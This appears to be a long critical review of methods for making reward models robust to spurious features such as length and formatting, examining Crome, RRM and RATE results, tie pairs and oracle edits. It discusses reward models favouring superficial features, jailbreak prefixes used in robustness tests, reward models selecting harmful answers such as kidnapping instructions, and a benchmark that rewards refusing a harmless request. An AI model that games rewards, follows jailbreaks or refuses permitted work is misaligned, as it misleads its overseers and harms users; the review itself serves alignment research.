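There is good evidence for choosing the tie pairs on which an earlier version of the model shows the strongest preference. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to recommend one of two hotels. Quality depended mainly on price, distance and star rating. Seven other fields, such as the age of the building, correlated positively with quality in the training data and negatively in the test data. Each tie pair matched a hotel with a copy of itself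 in which those seven fields had changed. The model chose the better hotel 74.6% of the time when trained with 500 random tie pairs, and 92.1% of the time with 500 chosen by this method. Moya and colleagues also show that some tie pairs increase a model's reliance on spurious features, so adding more tie pairs isn't always safe.

Filtering edited pairs has a serious drawback, because it also raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose the oracle makes 1,000 edits and mislabels 50, and the baseline is confidently right about 80% of all the pairs and unsure about the rest. The filter then drops 760 of the 950 correctly labelled pairs and keeps 190. It keeps all 50 mislabelled pairs, because the baseline either disagrees with the label or is unsure. The share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 21%. The real numbers could be better or worse, but an increase is hard to avoid, because the filter can't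 distinguish a pair that the baseline gets wrong from one that the oracle mislabelled. The oracle's pass-or-fail check therefore has to catch labelling errors before filtering.

### How much data, and at what cost?

The original dataset has about 60,000 pairs. The edits add roughly ten times that number and the tie pairs add the same again, which brings the total to about 1.26 million pairs, or 21 times the original. The checks and the filter reduce this to about 210,000 pairs, or 3.5 times the original. About 150,000 of those are new, so only about one in eight generated pairs is kept.

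The $120 estimate for generation assumes 600,000 edited answers at $0.40 per million output tokens, which works out to 500 tokens per edit. It excludes the cost of the oracle's input tokens. The tie pairs with unrelated questions need no new text. For training, Srivastava and colleagues give a cost of $300 for an RRM run, which uses a similar amount of data and takes 15 hours on eight A100 processors at $20 an hour for all eight. Training the baseline and running it on more than a million pairs would add to this cost.

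The full bill is therefore higher than $420, but still much lower than the cost of human labels. At $1 per label, the low end of Lambert's range, 150,000 human labels would cost $150,000.

### Does a tie between useless answers teach anything about useful ones?

During policy training, a reward model nearly always compares two relevant answers, so it has to ignore spurious features in those comparisons. However, Crome's standard tie pairs contain only irrelevant answers.

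Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to the score of any answer with bullet points. For the question about serial ports, it scores a bulleted essay on *The Chances* 0.5 above an equally irrelevant one without bullets. The tie term penalizes this difference, so training shrinks the bonus for all answers.

The second model scores the quality of the answer, adds 0.5 for bullet points, and multiplies the total by a relevance score between 0 and 1. Under the question about serial ports, both essays have a relevance of 0, so both score 0. The tie term is already at its minimum, so training on this pair does not change the model. Under the original question about the play, relevance is 1 and bullet points still add 0.5. Training on more tie pairs with unrelated questions would not remove that bonus, however many were used.

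Srivastava and colleagues' explanation fits the second model better. They expect the tie labels to teach a reward model to reward bullet points only when an answer is on topic. But if the question doesn't call for bullet points, even an on-topic answer shouldn't score higher for using them.

Liu and colleagues offer a proof that training on RRM's data removes the influence of artifacts, their term for spurious features. But they define an artifact as something that depends on the answers but not on the question. The second model's bonus depends on both, so the proof doesn't rule it out.

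Real reward models probably lie between these two. Any tie pair that survives the filter shows that the baseline scores some useless answers higher than others, so at least part of its bias resembles the first model's. But a large language model can easily tell that an essay on a comedy doesn't answer a question about serial ports. Giving every off-topic answer the same low score would satisfy all the tie pairs at once, and may be easier to learn than correcting many separate biases.

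Tie pairs that keep their question avoid this difficulty, but someone has to know that the two answers are equally good. Moya and colleagues knew because they had decided which hotel fields were irrelevant. According to a reply in the comments on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a LessWrong post about the earlier Moya paper, ties can't take a model beyond the judgement used to pick them. They can still reduce its reliance on cruder signals.

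### What happened with each kind of tie pair

In RRM, the ties made little difference. Liu and colleagues trained policies using reward models whose data either included or excluded the ties. Without the ties, the policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 fell from 52.5% to 51.7%, while its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test, rose from 8.31 to 8.44.

Srivastava and colleagues ran a fuller comparison on two tests. RewardBench measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. reWordBench repeats the exercise after changes, such as paraphrasing or odd punctuation, that shouldn't affect which answer is better. The figures are percentage points above or below RRM:

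| Tie pairs used with the edits | RewardBench | Its Chat-Hard part | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | −7.0 | +9.2 |
| Unrelated question | +5.4 | +0.7 | +8.1 |
| Paraphrase | +3.3 | −7.6 | +9.9 |
| Matched content | +3.4 | −5.3 | +12.5 |
| Unrelated question and matched content, in equal parts | +4.6 | −1.1 | +11.3 |

These figures contradict the paper's claim that every kind of tie pair outperformed edits alone. On RewardBench, paraphrases and matched content made no real difference. Ties with unrelated questions added almost two points, nearly all from Chat-Hard, a section of deliberately tricky comparisons. Many of the worse answers there respond to a slightly different question from the one asked, so it makes sense that training with mismatched questions would help. Safety accuracy barely changed (+13.2 with these ties and +13.5 without), so misplaced refusals don't seem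 to have done much harm in Crome.

reWordBench comes closer to testing whether the lesson carries over, because most of its changes leave the answers relevant. There, the ties with unrelated questions did 1.1 points worse than no ties at all, while matched content did 3.3 points better. The first difference is small enough that chance could account for much of it. Still, this is the pattern to expect if a reward model learns to treat useless answers alike and goes on rewarding style in useful ones.

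Srivastava and colleagues chose ties with unrelated questions for the standard version of Crome, which has the best RewardBench average. The equal mixture is the only option in the table that scores higher than edits alone on both tests.

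## Does training on such edits give a better reward model?

Srivastava and colleagues trained small reward models with and without the oracle's edits. The models trained with the edits picked the better answer more often on most tests, especially on questions about safety and reasoning, but did clearly worse on a few. The advantage shrinks when the original preference data are better, and there seems to be no independent replication.

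### The comparison

Srivastava and colleagues built their reward models from three small open-weight language models released in 2024: Google's Gemma-2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. By comparison, the model that *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* names as the leader on RewardBench in December 2025 has 70 billion parameters. The researchers turned each base model into both a scalar reward model, which scores one answer at a time, and a pairwise one, which compares two.

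There are two main baselines. The plain reward model trains only on the original UltraFeedback pairs, of which there are about 60,000. RRM adds shuffled answers and trains on about 230,000 examples, which is close to Crome's total. RRM is the more informative baseline because Crome could beat the plain model just by training on more data.

RewardBench has 2,985 questions in four parts: Chat (ordinary requests), Chat-Hard (tricky comparisons), Safety, and Reasoning (mathematics and code). The overall score is the average of the four. reWordBench reworks the same questions. Its data were not public, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from the published instructions and reported results for 23 of its 28 transformations.

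### Where the RewardBench gains come from

| Base model and type | Plain | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, scalar | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | 78.2 | 82.0 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, scalar | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | 53.8 | 66.2 | 70.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, scalar | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 |

Crome scores highest in every row, beating RRM by 1.1 to 5.5 points. The Gemma-2-9B results are averaged over three training runs. Crome's and RRM's average scores varied by less than 0.3 points between runs, so luck in training can't explain the gaps for that model. The other rows come from single runs.

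Safety and Reasoning account for more than 90% of the 5.3-point gain in the first row. Safety accuracy rose from RRM's 74.7% to 87.1%, and Reasoning from 87.3% to 94.4%. Both also improved in the other five rows. Chat fell slightly in five of the six rows, from scores already above 94%.

Results on Chat-Hard are much less consistent. Crome beat RRM in three rows and lost in three, including the one for the scalar Gemma-2-9B model (65.8% against 69.2%). This is surprising, because edits that change only one trait should help a model learn to make subtle comparisons. Without tie pairs, Crome scored about the same as the plain model on Chat-Hard, so the edits don't seem to help much with this kind of question.

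Srivastava and colleagues attribute the safety gain partly to refusals. For harmful requests in UltraFeedback, 17.2% of the chosen answers were refusals, compared with 21.3% of the oracle's upgrades of rejected answers. But the standard deviations are 9.5 and 13.3 points, so the difference could easily be noise.

Some of RewardBench's labels are also debatable. In one question, a user wants help drafting a legal notice to a neighbour about a shared fence, and the benchmark labels a refusal as the better answer. Crome, RRM and the plain model all picked the draft, as many people would.

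### Rewording, jailbreaks and appended code

On reWordBench, Crome's pairwise Gemma-2-9B model averaged 72.7%, compared with 64.7% for RRM and 60.0% for the plain model. For the scalar models, the averages were 69.8%, 65.7% and 61.5%, in the same order. With the other base models, Crome led RRM by 3.0 to 8.4 points.

With the pairwise Gemma-2-9B model, Crome gains an average of 9.1 points over RRM across the 23 transformations and improves on 21 of them. This average largely measures the safety improvement again, because about 60% of the total gain comes from four transformations that put a jailbreak prompt, a text written to get around a model's safety training, in front of a harmful request. Crome gained 50.7, 50.1 and 28.0 points on three of these and 1.8 on the fourth. The average gain on the other 19 is 4.2 points.

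The next largest gain, 24.5 points, is better evidence for the idea behind Crome. In the original mathematics questions, right and wrong answers usually come in different formats, and this transformation swaps the formats. A reward model that relies on the format will therefore pick the wrong answer. Crome also gained 5.6 points on paraphrases and 7.8 on extra spaces around punctuation.

On one test, Crome did 31.1 points worse than RRM. The test takes a correct and an incorrect piece of Python code and appends each to the other, so both answers contain the same code in a different order. Only the first piece runs, because it ends by returning a result. The reward model has to take this into account to choose the better answer, which is still the one that starts with the correct code.

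This loss is hard to interpret. It was 17.7 points when a different oracle wrote the edits, but Crome gained 19.8 points on the same test with Qwen2.5 as the base model. The scalar Gemma-2-9B model was about level with RRM on that test but lost 18.9 points on one that adds "# bad" comments to code. If Crome taught reward models to ignore irrelevant material in general, its results on these tests shouldn't vary so much with the base model and the type of reward model.

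### When the shorter answer is right

To test for length bias, Srivastava and colleagues selected the RewardBench questions where the correct answer was at least 20 tokens shorter than the incorrect one. On these 1,105 questions, the plain model was right 65.3% of the time, RRM 68.6% and Crome 83.1%. When the minimum gap was raised to 100 tokens, Crome's accuracy held steady, while that of the other two fell by about one or two percentage points.

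This result is less conclusive than it first appears. It looks like the strongest in the paper because a model that favours length should fail on this subset, but a reward model can get some of the questions right by recognising harm, without losing any of its preference for length. The correct answer to a harmful request is often a very short refusal, so such requests end up in the subset. In one published example, which asks how to plan a kidnapping, Crome picked "Sorry, but I can't assist with that", and both baselines picked step-by-step instructions.

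Srivastava and colleagues don't break the subset down by category, so we don't know how much of the 14.5-point gain comes from safety. They also don't report the opposite test, on questions where the *longer* answer is right. Only that test would show whether a model has overcorrected and marks long answers down, as some of the models that Fein and colleagues tested did.

### Instruction following, mathematics and the held-out data

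RewardBench 2 is a harder successor to RewardBench. The reward model usually has to find the one good answer among four, so guessing scores about 25%. These are the results for the Gemma-2-9B models:

| Part of RewardBench 2 | Plain | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 58.7 | 55.8 | 65.3 |
| Precise instruction following | 33.8 | 37.5 | 31.9 |
| Mathematics | 63.9 | 66.1 | 61.8 |
| Safety | 54.9 | 57.3 | 66.7 |
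| Focus (staying on topic) | 58.6 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Ties (several equally good answers) | 77.9 | 79.9 | 81.9 |
| Average | 58.0 | 62.0 | 63.6 |

Crome has the best average, but it leads RRM by only 1.6 points and scores lower than RRM on three of the six parts. It also scores lower than the plain model on instruction following and mathematics.

Those two losses involve few questions and could be chance. The percentages are consistent with Crome getting 51 of 160 instruction-following questions right, against 60 for RRM, and 113 of 183 mathematics questions, against 121. Still, these results give no evidence that Crome made the reward model better at mathematics. The 7-point gain on RewardBench's Reasoning part might suggest that it did, but that part mixes mathematics with code, and its mathematics answers have the telltale formats described above.

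The gains in factuality and safety are much larger, at more than nine points each. One would hope for a gain in factuality in particular, because the method's oracle writes versions of an answer with incorrect facts.

Crome also did slightly worse on UltraFeedback pairs held out from training. The pairwise models agreed with the labels 74.6% (plain), 75.2% (RRM) and 74.0% (Crome) of the time, and the scalar ones 74.6%, 74.8% and 74.0%. These labels come from GPT-4's ratings. If some of them favour length or polish, a reward model that ignores both should agree with them less often, so a small loss is not necessarily bad. But the result is equally consistent with Gemini and GPT-4 applying different standards for a good answer, in which case Crome has moved the reward model from GPT-4's standards towards Gemini's.

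### Do better reward models produce better answers?

Srivastava and colleagues tested whether the reward model leads to better answers by using it to train Gemma-2-9B as a policy. In each of three rounds, the policy generated four answers to every question, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trained the policy on these pairs, making answers like the best one more likely.

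They evaluated the policy on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model to compare the policy's answers with reference answers. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the language model's tendency to favour longer answers. The comparison includes ODIN, an earlier method that learns separate rewards for quality and length.

| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
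|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 52.4 | 77.7 | 3,572 |
| ODIN | 41.5 | 38.5 | 1,866 |
| RRM | 56.2 | 79.6 | 3,774 |
| Crome | 59.9 | 78.5 | 3,445 |

Crome's policy has the highest length-controlled win rate, 3.7 points above that of RRM's policy, though its raw win rate is 1.1 points lower. Its answers are about 9% shorter than those of RRM's policy. Its raw rate is 18.6 points above its length-controlled rate, compared with 23.4 points for RRM's policy and 25.3 for the plain model's. Crome therefore reduced the policy's reliance on length, but much of it remains.

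The reward models can also select answers without any policy training. In one test, Crome and RRM each picked one of 32 answers to each question. GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice on 45% of questions and RRM's on 22%, with ties on the rest. GPT-4 was told to focus on content and mostly ignore style, formatting and length. Crome is designed to apply the same standard, so a judge with other priorities might have found a smaller difference. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Crome had a small but consistent lead over both baselines.

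The safety results are more worrying than the paper suggests, because all three reward models chose harmful answers more often when they had more answers to choose from. On WildGuardTest, which measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, Crome's chosen answer was harmful 32.2% of the time when it chose between two answers and 39.4% when it chose among 32. RRM went from 32.5% to 41.7% and the plain model from 32.8% to 42.1%. A reward model that reliably scored refusals above harmful answers should do better with more answers, because at least one refusal is more likely to be among them. Crome was the safest of the three at every number of answers, and all three refused harmless requests at similar rates.

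### More data, better data and a weaker oracle

Crome costs more per training example than RRM because it needs an oracle. To compensate, Srivastava and colleagues gave RRM 25% and 50% more data. Its RewardBench average barely changed (82.8% and 82.6%, from 82.5%), while Crome scored 87.9%. Crome scored just under 86% even with two thirds of its usual data. They based RRM's extra data on the $120 estimate for the edits, which leaves out some of the oracle's work. Even more data would probably not have changed the outcome, though, since RRM barely improved with the extra data it got.

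The paper doesn't include a harder comparison, which would use the same oracle budget for ordinary labels. Gemini would read pairs of answers and pick the better one, and the reward model would train on its choices. Crome's advantage over RRM could come from the edits, from access to Gemini's judgment in any form, or both, and only a baseline like this could separate their effects.

The original preference data matter a great deal. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20,000 pairs from Skywork, a more carefully curated dataset. The plain model averaged 85.4% across the four parts of RewardBench, RRM 88.6% and Crome 90.4%. Crome still beat RRM in every part and on reWordBench (81.6% against 79.7%), but its overall lead was under two points on both tests. Even the safety gain shrank from 12.4 points to 1.2. Switching from 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs to 20,000 Skywork pairs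 raised the plain model's average by 6.6 points, more than Crome's edits added to RRM in any row of the first table.

The edits probably help on UltraFeedback partly by repairing weaknesses in that dataset, especially on safety. A developer who already has good preference data should expect a smaller improvement.

Srivastava and colleagues also replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with the open-weight Gemma 3 27B. The average score fell from 87.8% to 85.2% on RewardBench and from 73.1% to 67.9% on reWordBench. Both scores are still above RRM's (82.5% and 64.7%), although the Chat-Hard score fell below RRM's.

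They read this as a sign that the strength lies in the causal method and not only in the oracle's knowledge. The method does work with a weaker oracle, but how well it works depends heavily on the oracle. With the same procedure and a weaker oracle, about half of the RewardBench gain over RRM disappeared, along with more than half of the reWordBench gain.

### Does beating the oracle show that the reward model learned more than its opinions?

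When the oracles judged RewardBench, each scored lower than the Crome reward model trained on its edits. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 85.0%, and the model trained on its edits scored 87.9%. Gemma 3 27B scored 83.0%, and the model trained on its edits scored 85.2%. Srivastava and colleagues call this a critical result and say it proves that Crome is "not merely 'laundering' the oracle's preferences" by copying them into a smaller model.

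They suggest that a language model may have learned what makes an answer good but fail to use that knowledge when it judges two answers directly, and that asking for traits and edits draws it out. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because the oracles judged without rubrics or any special prompt. A better test would have Gemini list its five traits for each question before judging by them. If its score rose to 88%, the students would no longer have an advantage over it.

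The student also had something the oracle didn't, namely 60,000 preference pairs. The baselines show how much those are worth:

| Part of RewardBench | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Best baseline without an oracle | Crome, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 97.9 (plain, pairwise) | 97.5 |
| Chat-Hard | 69.1 | 71.1 (RRM, pairwise) | 72.7 |
| Safety | 86.3 | 77.5 (plain, pairwise) | 87.0 |
| Reasoning | 90.9 | 94.4 (RRM, scalar) | 94.6 |

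On three of RewardBench's four parts, a 9-billion-parameter reward model trained without any edits from Gemini beat Gemini. The scalar RRM also beat Gemma 3 27B overall, 83.5% to 83.0%. A reward model can therefore outscore these oracles on RewardBench without anything that Crome adds.

Safety is the exception, because Crome scores within a point of the oracle and neither baseline comes close. With Gemma 3 27B as the oracle, the reward model scored 83.5% on Safety and the oracle scored 86.1%. We would expect this pattern if the reward model learned its safety standards from the oracle, and it looks a lot like copying. That isn't necessarily a problem, since the oracle's safety standards are better than UltraFeedback's.

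A higher score would not rule out inherited bias. Suppose an oracle scores answers higher when they end with a summary, and also makes unrelated factual mistakes. A student could learn that bias from the edits, learn to avoid many of the factual mistakes from the preference data, and still score higher than the oracle. One could test for this by checking whether Crome's errors fall on the same questions as Gemini's more often than RRM's errors do, but Srivastava and colleagues report only the totals.

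### Do the traits have to be the right ones?

Srivastava and colleagues tested whether the oracle's trait lists matter by replacing them with the fixed list of emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice. With the oracle's lists, Crome scored 4.6 points higher on average: 7.1 higher on Chat-Hard, 7.4 on Safety and 4.6 on Reasoning, but 0.7 lower on Chat. The researchers conclude that causal traits are important.

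The experiment changed two things at once, though. It replaced traits that are supposed to be causal with mostly spurious ones, and it used the same traits for every question instead of having the oracle choose them separately for each. Either change could have produced the gap. Testing a fixed list of *good* traits, such as accuracy, completeness, clarity, relevance and conciseness, would separate the two explanations. The fixed list might do nearly as well as the oracle's lists, since those often consist of similar traits, and it would save a call to the oracle for every question.

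The 4.6-point deficit leaves the version with spurious traits at about 83%, still above the plain model and roughly level with RRM. This is surprising, because training a reward model on edits to emoji and sentence voice should make it worse. Perhaps the tie pairs made up for the damage, or edits for traits like fluency also changed the real quality of the responses. Either way, some of Crome's advantage over the plain model seems not to depend on choosing the right traits.

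### What later work adds

Research published in 2026 mostly cites Crome without running it, but Lu and colleagues tested RRM independently, using the same base models and different training data. RRM raised the scalar Gemma-2-9B model's RewardBench average from 83.1% to 84.4%, a smaller gain than the 4.3 points in Srivastava and colleagues' experiment. Lu and colleagues' own method, which favours answers from which a decoder can reconstruct the question, reached 85.4% without any edited answers. Crome's scalar model scored 85.5%. The training data differ, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but a score at this level is not evidence for edits in particular.

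The closest thing to a replication is a baseline in *BiasReducer* (2026). Liu, Miao and colleagues further trained five finished reward models, with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters, either on pairs made by editing particular attributes or with RRM's procedure. On three benchmarks that focus on bias, the edited pairs raised average accuracy by 2.0, 4.2 and 3.5 points, and RRM raised it by 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6. The edited pairs did better than RRM for only one of the five models, though for that model they did better on all three benchmarks, by up to 7.8 points.

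This reverses Crome's result, but the edits here changed the same attributes for every question, mainly ones a reward model should ignore, such as length, confidence, flattery and emoji. The setup is therefore closer to Srivastava and colleagues' experiment with spurious traits, where edits also did about as well as RRM at best. The two results suggest that edits along a fixed list of superficial features help little more than shuffled answers. Neither result shows whether edits along well-chosen traits would keep their advantage on newer models.

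Liu and colleagues got much larger gains (8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points) without retraining the reward model. Their method finds the directions in the model's internal representation that correspond to each attribute and adjusts the final layer so that the score depends less on them. For a bias that someone has already identified, this may be easier than writing new training data. Crome may have an advantage on biases nobody has identified, but benchmarks built around known biases can't measure it.

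Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) question whether an oracle can find a reward model's weaknesses without using that model. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, they use the reward model to guide the writing. A policy trained to give good answers proposes likely next words, and the procedure repeatedly chooses words that lower the reward model's score. The result should be a good answer that the reward model wrongly scores low. They compared this with asking a language model for variations on named attributes. The attribute prompts found bad answers that the reward model overrated but failed to find good answers that it underrated.

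Crome's filter is a partial remedy because it uses a baseline reward model, but it can only select from what the oracle wrote. If the oracle rarely writes good answers in a style the reward model scores low, those cases will be missing from the training data no matter how many edits the oracle produces.

Some newer methods avoid free-form edits by a language model. *DynaCF* (2026) uses fixed rules to change surface features while keeping the main content, and trains Qwen3 reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) leaves the answers unchanged and splits the reward model's internal representation into a part that may influence the score and a part that may not. Fixed rules can't add a subtle error to an explanation of the greenhouse effect, as Crome's oracle did, but they are less likely than a language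 model to change something by accident.

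## Does an edit change only the trait it names?

An edit often changes more than the trait it names. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite film reviews to switch the first letter from a vowel to a consonant, or the reverse. They told it to change nothing else, but it also corrected the spelling. A reward model scored some of the corrected reviews much higher, and anyone who assumed that only the first letter had changed would conclude that the reward model penalises opening vowels.

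An edit that changes two things causes a similar problem in training. The reward model receives only two answers and a label, without the name of the intended trait, so it can learn from any difference between the answers.

### Rewriting an answer twice

Reber and colleagues wanted to measure how strongly an existing reward model responds to an attribute $W$, which an answer either has ($W=1$) or lacks ($W=0$). Their target is the average treatment effect,

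$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y(1)) - R(x, y(0))\big]$$

where $y(1)$ and $y(0)$ are versions of one answer that differ only in $W$. Real datasets don't contain such pairs. The naive method compares the average reward of answers that have the attribute with the average of those that lack it, so if answers with the attribute also contain more typos, it counts the typos too. Comparing each answer with a rewritten copy of itself avoids that problem, but brings in whatever else the rewriter changed.

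RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, adds a step. The language model rewrites the answer to flip the attribute, then rewrites the result to flip it back. RATE compares these two rewrites and leaves the original out. If $y'$ is the first rewrite of an answer $y$ and $y''$ is the second, each answer contributes

$$\delta = \begin{cases} R(x, y'') - R(x, y') & \text{if } y \text{ has the attribute} \\ R(x, y') - R(x, y'') & \text{if it doesn't} \end{cases}$$

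and the average of $\delta$ over the dataset is the estimate. For a test with a known answer, Reber and colleagues added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. One review went through these stages:

| Version | Opening words | Starts with a vowel | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe" | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | "Great to see some" | no | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | "It was great to see some" | yes | −5.6 |

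Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which looks like a large penalty for the vowel. RATE compares the two rewrites, which both have clean spelling, and gives the correct result, −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

### When does the error cancel?

Suppose the reward is a sum of two parts,

$$R = g(W, Z) + h(\xi)$$

where $Z$ is everything the rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic, and $\xi$ is everything it might change by accident, such as spelling. For a review that starts with a vowel, the single-rewrite comparison gives $g(1,Z) - g(0,Z) + h(\xi) - h(\xi')$, where $\xi'$ is the spelling after one rewrite. The last two terms don't cancel if the original was full of typos. RATE gives $g(1,Z) - g(0,Z) + h(\xi'') - h(\xi')$, where $\xi''$ is the spelling after two rewrites. If $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ come from the same distribution, the last two terms are equal on average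 and drop out.

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average if the rewriter's accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and the effect of those changes on the reward simply adds to the effect of the attribute. Under these assumptions, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ answers. They present the theorem only as proof that imperfect rewrites can work at all.

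The first assumption holds for a habit like correcting typos, but not for the other changes that come with editing Crome's traits. If an oracle makes an answer clearer by adding an explanation and less clear by removing one, the two rewrites differ in length as well as clarity. RATE attributes both differences to clarity, and would still do so if the oracle rewrote the answer a third or fourth time.

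Some attributes don't apply to certain texts. When asked to give a neutral question about folding clothes a negative tone, GPT-4o produced a question about folding them so that they are "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues dealt with such cases by reading samples and avoiding datasets where the attribute made little sense.

### How much difference the correction makes

As Reber and colleagues added more typos to the reviews beginning with a vowel, the naive and single-rewrite estimates fell further below zero, while RATE's stayed close to it. In another test, they used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model and selected reviews so that longer ones were more often positive. Length should have had almost no effect on the classifier's score. The naive estimate was badly wrong. The single-rewrite estimate was near zero but drifted as the correlation between length and positive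 sentiment grew, while RATE's stayed steady.

On leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger estimates than RATE for the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' reputation for favouring length may come mainly from naive measurement. One model built to correct another's length bias had improved less than it seemed, and may have begun to penalise complexity.

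The paper's random samples show how this can happen. An uncapitalised paragraph about early shooting games scored 0.117. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.155, but when GPT-4o shortened that version again, the score fell only to 0.147, so most of the gain apparently came from tidying the prose. Across the eight length samples printed from this dataset, the estimated effect of length averages 0.019 under the single-rewrite comparison and is positive every time, while under RATE's comparison it averages 0.002 and is negative three times. The gap is striking, though eight samples are too few to be conclusive.

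This evidence doesn't show that length bias is a myth, though. In their padding test, Fein and colleagues directly changed the length of correct answers and found reward models that erred in both directions. Opposite errors on different questions can average out to near zero.

### Later uses of the double rewrite

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses RATE's procedure to build test pairs. A language model rewrites an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrites that version to produce a new baseline, so both answers contain the kinds of changes the rewriter tends to make. People judged 100 such pairs per feature. Comparing their choices with a reward model's shows whether the model favours the feature more than people do, with less risk that an incidental change, such as a spelling correction, affected either set of choices.

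*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses single rewrites but tests them in both directions. The system proposes behaviours, such as a friendlier tone, that might explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. An editor then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation counts as confirmed only if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. This guards against an editor that polishes everything, because polish would raise both scores.

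The double test is harder to pass. For one reward model, adding a behaviour that GPT-4o had proposed raised the score 45.6% of the time and removing it lowered the score 43.5% of the time, but both happened in only 35.6% of cases. Adding worked more often than removing in 21 of the 24 combinations of method and reward model that He and colleagues report. Edits that accidentally polish the answer would produce this pattern, but low-scoring answers may also be easier to improve.

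Srivastava and colleagues cite RATE's warning about accidental changes and describe a way to use it in training. The oracle degrades an answer, then restores the damaged trait while keeping the rest of the degraded copy's style. The original and the restored copy form a tie pair, which trains the reward model to ignore any accidental changes left by the two rewrites. Standard Crome omits these pairs and compares every edit with its original, as the single-rewrite method does. Using both upgrades and degradations gives it some protection, because the oracle's habits appear in the winning answer of one kind of pair and the losing answer of the other. How much protection depends on the balance between the two kinds after filtering, which the paper doesn't report.

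### A Clarity edit that removed the explanation

When the oracle degraded the Clarity of the global-warming answer, it made a change that no second rewrite would cancel. It deleted the sentence saying that greenhouse gases trap heat, the phrase "leading to warming effects" and the example about cleared forests, 35 words in all. The remaining text is as easy to read as before but no longer explains why the planet warms, which most people would call a loss of completeness.

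The deletion also made the answer more accurate, because the forest example contained its false claim about reflected sunlight. So an edit meant to lower clarity made the answer less complete, shorter and more accurate. The label is still defensible, since a table of causes that explains nothing is probably worse than one that explains them with a mistake. But the pair again trains the reward model to prefer completeness. A cleaner edit would have kept every fact and made the sentences harder to follow. The Clarity upgrade mostly adds explanation rather than making the existing sentences easier to follow, so neither Clarity pair has much to do with clear writing.

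The oracle's instructions help explain why it passed the edit. The checking prompt contains the question, both versions and the five elements for the trait being edited, but not the elements for the other four traits. Stating the mechanism is one of the Clarity elements, so deleting the mechanism looks like a proper Clarity edit. The prompt doesn't show that the oracle had also listed the mechanism under Accuracy and Completeness.

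### Why a self-check is weak evidence

A model can catch slips when it checks its own edits, and it sometimes rejects one, as with the failed Conciseness upgrade. It is much less likely to catch a misunderstanding. If it treats missing explanations as a lack of clarity when it edits, it will probably do the same when it checks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 edits change something they shouldn't. If the checker's weaknesses are unrelated to the editor's and it misses one bad edit in five, it passes 20 of them. If 60 of the 100 come from a misunderstanding that the editor and checker share, it passes all 60 and eight of the other 40, for a total of 68. A high pass rate would look equally reassuring in both cases.

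*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter method. Claude Opus edits texts to change or remove every sign of a person's gender, and may declare an edit infeasible. A different model, Claude Sonnet, then judges the rewrite. Both models come from Anthropic, so they may still miss the same errors, and gender is easier to identify than clarity because it shows up in names and pronouns. Even so, Crome could easily add both the option to decline and the separate judge. If its oracle had been allowed to decline, it might not have tried to shorten an answer that was already short.

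It would also help not to tell the checker which trait the edit was meant to change. Given only the two versions and the list of five traits, the checker could identify which traits had changed. If it chose "completeness" for the Clarity edit, the mismatch would be obvious.

### Crome's checks on length, flattery and refusals

Srivastava and colleagues looked for side effects in the edited data as a whole. They plotted the winner's length minus the loser's for each pair. The distribution was similar for edited and original pairs, but the edited pairs were more tightly concentrated around zero. This counts in Crome's favour, because a small difference in length gives a reward model less to exploit.

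The plot doesn't show that the edits are free of length bias. Resembling the original data doesn't rule out the bias, because those data are one source of it. The plot also combines all the traits, so Conciseness pairs with shorter winners can offset Clarity pairs with longer ones. The overall distribution could centre on zero even if nearly every Clarity upgrade made the answer longer. A separate plot for each trait would show whether this happens.

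For sycophancy, GPT-4.1 mini rated answers from 1 to 5 on how far they used flattery or agreement to reinforce the user's opinion. The rejected answers scored low, and so did the upgraded answers made from them. Using a judge from another company is better than the self-check, but the test is easy to pass, since a user who asks for a table of causes has given the oracle no opinion to reinforce. Srivastava and colleagues say the result "strongly validates" the oracle's criteria, but one side effect that was unlikely in most of the data is too little evidence for that conclusion.

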